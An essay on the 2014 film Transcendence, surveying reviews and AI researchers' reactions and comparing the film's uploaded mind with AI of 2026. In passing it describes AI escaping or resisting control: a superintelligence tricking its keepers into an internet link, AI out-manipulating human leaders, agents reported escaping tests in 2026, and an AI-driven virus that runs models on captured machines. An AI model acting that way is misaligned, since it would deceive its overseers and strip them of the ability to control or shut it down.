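Michael Atkinson, reviewing the film in the June 2014 issue of *Sight and Sound*, compared its plot to *Frankenstein*. He was glad that a mainstream film had dared to doubt the benefits of virtual life, but he found it "far too timid and compromised" to do its questions justice. He advised viewers not to worry about the fake jargon and scrolling code. He objected more to plot holes, such as a software virus that goes into a vein.

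Several critics thought the film was hostile to AI. MaryAnn Johanson, who writes Flick Filosopher, complained that popular culture has decided to condemn AI "before it even exists". Corliss (2014), in *Transcendence Has Only Artificial Intelligence*, called the film a dramatized debate that ends up siding with the Luddites while relying on computers for its own effects. But Michel Maharbiz, an electrical engineer at Berkeley who advised the filmmakers, told Sloan Science and Film that the film was fairly benign, because "in the end the machine wasn't so bad". He is right about the ending, but viewers don't learn that the uploaded Will meant well until the last few minutes, after they have spent most of two hours watching one character after another come to fear him.

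Johanson also complained that the uploaded Will, who is supposed to be smarter than everyone who has ever lived, falls for a trick she thought he should have countered "in a nanosecond". A reader objected in the comments that nobody tricks Will, since he uploads the virus on purpose to save Max. Johanson replied that a mind with so much computing power should still have been able to isolate the virus and write an antivirus at once. The reader agreed that a virus could not touch something that powerful, and concluded that Will had given up. Johanson's revised complaint is fair. The film explains why Will accepts the virus, but its only explanation for why he cannot survive it is that the shelling has left him short of power.

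Disembodied minds were easier to unplug in older films. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction places the uploaded Will in a line of detached brains that goes back to the 1942–43 novel *Donovan's Brain*. According to Locus' *The Colossus of Northern California* (2014), the brains in the earlier films are only slightly superhuman, and the heroes may just have to dodge energy blasts until they can unplug the machine that keeps the brain alive. Locus considers this the most significant difference between *Transcendence* and its predecessors.

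Vice's *The Pop Singularity of ‘Transcendence’* compares the film with ideas from AI research. In the "Busy Child" scenario, from James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, a superintelligence emerges in a laboratory and has to persuade or trick its keepers into connecting it to the internet. The film's equivalent is Evelyn's satellite link. The article objects that love makes her decision to connect the AI too easy, because she never has to ask why anyone should trust a mind that people cannot understand, or whether refusing to trust it would be too risky.

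Vice says the film fails but may be the first to show the singularity as most people now imagine it. The singularity is the point at which machines become smarter than people and begin to improve themselves faster than anyone can follow. The popular version comes largely from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who combines it with nanotechnology, genetic engineering and a refusal to accept death. The uploaded Will has all of these. Reason's *Singularity Cinema* finds it realistic that Will's desert laboratory scares the government into trying to shut him down.

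### What researchers took seriously

Stuart Russell wrote about the film in a *Huffington Post* essay of 29 April 2014, *Transcendence: An AI Researcher Enjoys Watching His Own Execution*. The Conversation has called him the real-life equivalent of Will Caster because he also works on AI at Berkeley. In the essay, he dismissed some of the technical details as "a non-starter" but considered superhuman AI quite possible. He wrote that AI researchers must "take seriously the possibility that their research might actually succeed", as nuclear physicists and genetic engineers had to before them.

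Russell said much the same on Science Friday on 9 May, alongside Christof Koch, the chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science. The World's *Scientists are starting to worry about ‘conscious’ machines* (2014) reports him saying that once a machine can improve its own software and hardware, "there's no limit to how smart it can become", and that people would find it very difficult to predict or control. Koch thought AI might be humanity's final invention within fifty to a hundred years. Both thought the risk was real, although they found the film's science fairly absurd.

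They also discussed consciousness, which the film treats as its central mystery. When Tagger asks the uploaded Will to prove that he is self-aware, Will asks whether Tagger can prove his own self-awareness. Koch agreed that nobody can settle the question from outside. Programmers could make a machine that acts as if it has feelings and says that it does, but without an agreed theory of consciousness, nobody would know whether it really had them. Russell said that if someone gave him a trillion dollars to build a conscious machine, he would return the money because he had no idea how to do it.

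Russell, however, does not think the danger depends on consciousness. In a *New York Times* essay, he wrote that the problem is not Hollywood's robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate humans (Russell, 2019). He worries about machines that can look further ahead than people and will pursue whatever objectives people give them. The uploaded Will is an odd case because he is conscious and hates nobody, yet still frightens everyone by how he fulfills his wife's wishes.

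The most famous response to the film is *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *The Independent* on 1 May 2014 by four scientists, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They warn that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction, which is tempting with such a film in cinemas, could be "our worst mistake in history".

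Hawking and colleagues mention the film only once more after that opening, when they write that an explosive transition to superhuman AI is possible, "although it might play out differently from in the movie". The rest of the piece concerns autonomous weapons, jobs and the shortage of serious research on AI risk outside a few non-profit institutes. They compare humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilization will arrive in a few decades and reply that they will leave the lights on. They don't discuss uploading, the virus or the blackout. Pfister said that the effects of technology depend on who controls it. Hawking and colleagues accept this for AI in the short term, but they think its long-term effects depend on "whether it can be controlled at all".

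The article therefore used the film to issue a warning and did not endorse its plot. Some press coverage blurred this distinction. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* presented it as certain that "the movie got him thinking", though the article in *The Independent* never says that Hawking had seen the film. The *Independent* headline probably encouraged the idea by attributing a mention of the film to Hawking. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge gave the piece a different title, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*, which refers to the film only through a pun.

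### The film's AI compared with the systems of 2026

Specialists were most skeptical about mind uploading. Koch pointed out that the brain has about a quadrillion synapses, the contact points between nerve cells, and that nobody knows how much detail a copy of them would need. If it had to include every molecule, he said, science was "almost infinitely far removed" from doing it. Scientists could not yet accurately simulate even a worm with 302 nerve cells. Russell found the upload the hardest part of the film to believe, because the characters just attach "probably twenty-five electrodes" to Will's scalp and drill into his brain a little.

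The film's own advisers would not defend the upload. Maharbiz and his Berkeley colleague Jose Carmena went through the script line by line and spent ten hours with Pfister's team. Carmena told Sloan Science and Film that he did not know whether anyone could ever upload a monkey's brain. His laboratory records nerve cells and translates their activity into an intention, such as moving an arm or a cursor. He called uploading experience "a huge leap" from that. The procedure on screen is a compromise between looking like brain surgery and staying within a PG-13 rating.

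Brain mapping has advanced since then, but it is still far from the film's procedure. According to the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, hundreds of scientists needed six years to map a fly's brain, which is the size of a poppy seed. Researchers expect mapping a mouse's brain to take another 10 to 15 years. Even a finished map is not a working copy, as biologists had mapped the worm's wiring decades before Koch said that nobody could simulate it properly.

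Companies train the leading AI models of 2026 on vast amounts of text and other data from many people, rather than copying them from a brain. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that although such models learn to mimic humans, they have capabilities beyond those of any one person. The uploaded Will starts out with one man's knowledge and marriage. Evelyn protects him because she believes he is her husband, and nobody has that reason to protect a model trained on the writing of millions of people.

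Russell and Hawking accepted the principle behind the machine's sudden growth once it is online. In their article, they trace it to Irving Good, who realized in 1965 that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design. But Maharbiz was amused by the speed in the film, where a vast sentient machine seems to upload itself by satellite in 32 seconds, when he could not download a YouTube clip in that time.

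Today's models get most of their abilities from long training runs in data centres, before the public uses them. Their developers don't usually agonize over whether to connect them to the internet, a dilemma that Rusty Niall (2024), in *What did Transcendence (2014) Get Right About AI and Freedom?*, calls "quaint" because any large AI project would now be online from the start. The agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 did so through technical faults and misunderstandings, not because someone like Evelyn released them. The film's picture of an AI spreading from computer to computer has aged better. Clark, in the AI newsletter *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus that uses AI models to break into computers and then runs the models on the hardware it captures.

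**Nanotechnology.** The AI expert Barney Pell wrote in *Recode* that the film's self-organizing particles "could quite possibly violate laws of physics". Maharbiz said outright that they break "tons of laws of thermodynamics". He cited the scene where the particles rebuild shattered solar panels, which would take far too much energy to do so quickly. He said that real nanotechnology is used in house paint, and that researchers are using it to record from cells and regrow tissue, but that this is a long way from what the film shows.

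Vice connects the particles with "gray goo", an old fear that self-copying machines could consume the planet. AI models in 2026 have no such machines. They act through software and whatever equipment and people it can reach. The film's advisers found the particles in the rain, which no off switch could reach, among its least credible elements.

Researchers said little about the hybrids, whose bodies the uploaded Will can take over. Carmena works on reading signals from the brain, which is very different from controlling a whole person. Hawking and colleagues instead imagined AI gaining power over people by "out-manipulating human leaders". This needs no implants and is much closer to what a language model could attempt, since language models work with words.

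Critics and viewers argued more about whether the control was wrong. Johanson called it "pretty frakkin' evil" to turn people into automatons without their permission. The reader who had defended the uploaded Will answered that Will saved their lives and that most of them had volunteered. Johanson replied that they had volunteered for a cure, and that nothing in the film shows them agreeing to let him use their bodies. Her argument is the stronger one. Rusty Niall is more sympathetic to the bargain, in which people give up some freedom for health and a clean environment, though a bargain requires both sides to know the terms. Niall thinks RIFT treats freedom as if no other good mattered.

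Vice calls a virus built from the uploaded Will's source code "a folly" because many AI systems are black boxes whose inner workings nobody understands, and because such an intelligence would have rearranged its own code long before. The first reason is weak, since people can delete a program without understanding it. The second is better, but the film partly answers it, because Max works from a fresh sample that RIFT took from a captured hybrid.

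An AI model in 2026 is mainly a very large file of numbers learned in training. A program that recognized the file could delete it, but a copy that someone had altered or encrypted would be harder to recognize, and another company's model would be a different file. Deleting the file would leave the rest of the computer working, so there would be no blackout unless the power company depended on the model.

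### Did the film come too early?

Three days before *Transcendence* opened in the United States, *IndieWire* was already asking in a headline whether the film was ahead of its time. Atkinson predicted instead that within a few years everyone would have completely forgotten it.

Later articles about the film are not very flattering. In *Johnny Depp's Worst Sci-Fi Movie*, a tenth-anniversary article for *Inverse*, Britt wrote that the film is fun to watch today but feels as if someone wrote it 40 years ago, not 10. According to the subtitle, any prescience is "entirely coincidental". Britt credits the film with one success, its portrayal of a Silicon Valley celebrity who was unpleasant before the upload and worse afterwards, because AI "just" gave him a bigger platform.

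Rusty Niall had long hoped to restore the reputation of *Transcendence*, as later critics did for *Blade Runner*, which was also poorly received at first. On a third viewing he began to agree with the original critics. He objected that the characters change sides without a struggle. Tagger, for instance, joins the people who murdered his colleagues after the uploaded Will answers the question about self-awareness in the same words as PINN, the laboratory's earlier AI. Niall points out that Will could have programmed that answer into PINN himself, or the uploaded copy could have remembered it.

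Peterbencze (2026), in *Marvel Star Paul Bettany's Sci-Fi Movie With Johnny Depp*, calls the film a dud with immense potential and finds the plot derivative, but does not suggest that its AI has proved accurate. *Pourquoi le flop SF oublié de Johnny Depp revient avec l'IA* (2026), published by the French site Begeek when the film returned on the free streaming service Tubi, comes closer to a defence. It says the film arrived "too early, or badly calibrated", and sees a fairly obvious parallel with current debates about generative AI. Begeek considers the timing better now but does not treat a comeback as certain, and it reports that 37% of the audience ratings on Rotten Tomatoes are favorable. A viewer wrote on Rotten Tomatoes in January 2026 that the first half was "an interestingly early exploration of the threats posed by AI", but that the rest descended into incoherence.

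The film has not become more accurate, although people have more reason to watch it now that they use AI every day and can stream it for free. It would deserve credit for foresight only if it had got something right that others had not already said. The fear of a machine that improves itself beyond human control goes back at least to Good in 1965, and *Colossus: The Forbin Project* put a computer in charge of the world in 1970. Barrat had described the escape onto the internet a year before *Transcendence* came out. The film's more distinctive inventions, a mind copied through electrodes and particles that heal the sick and clean the rain, remain fiction.
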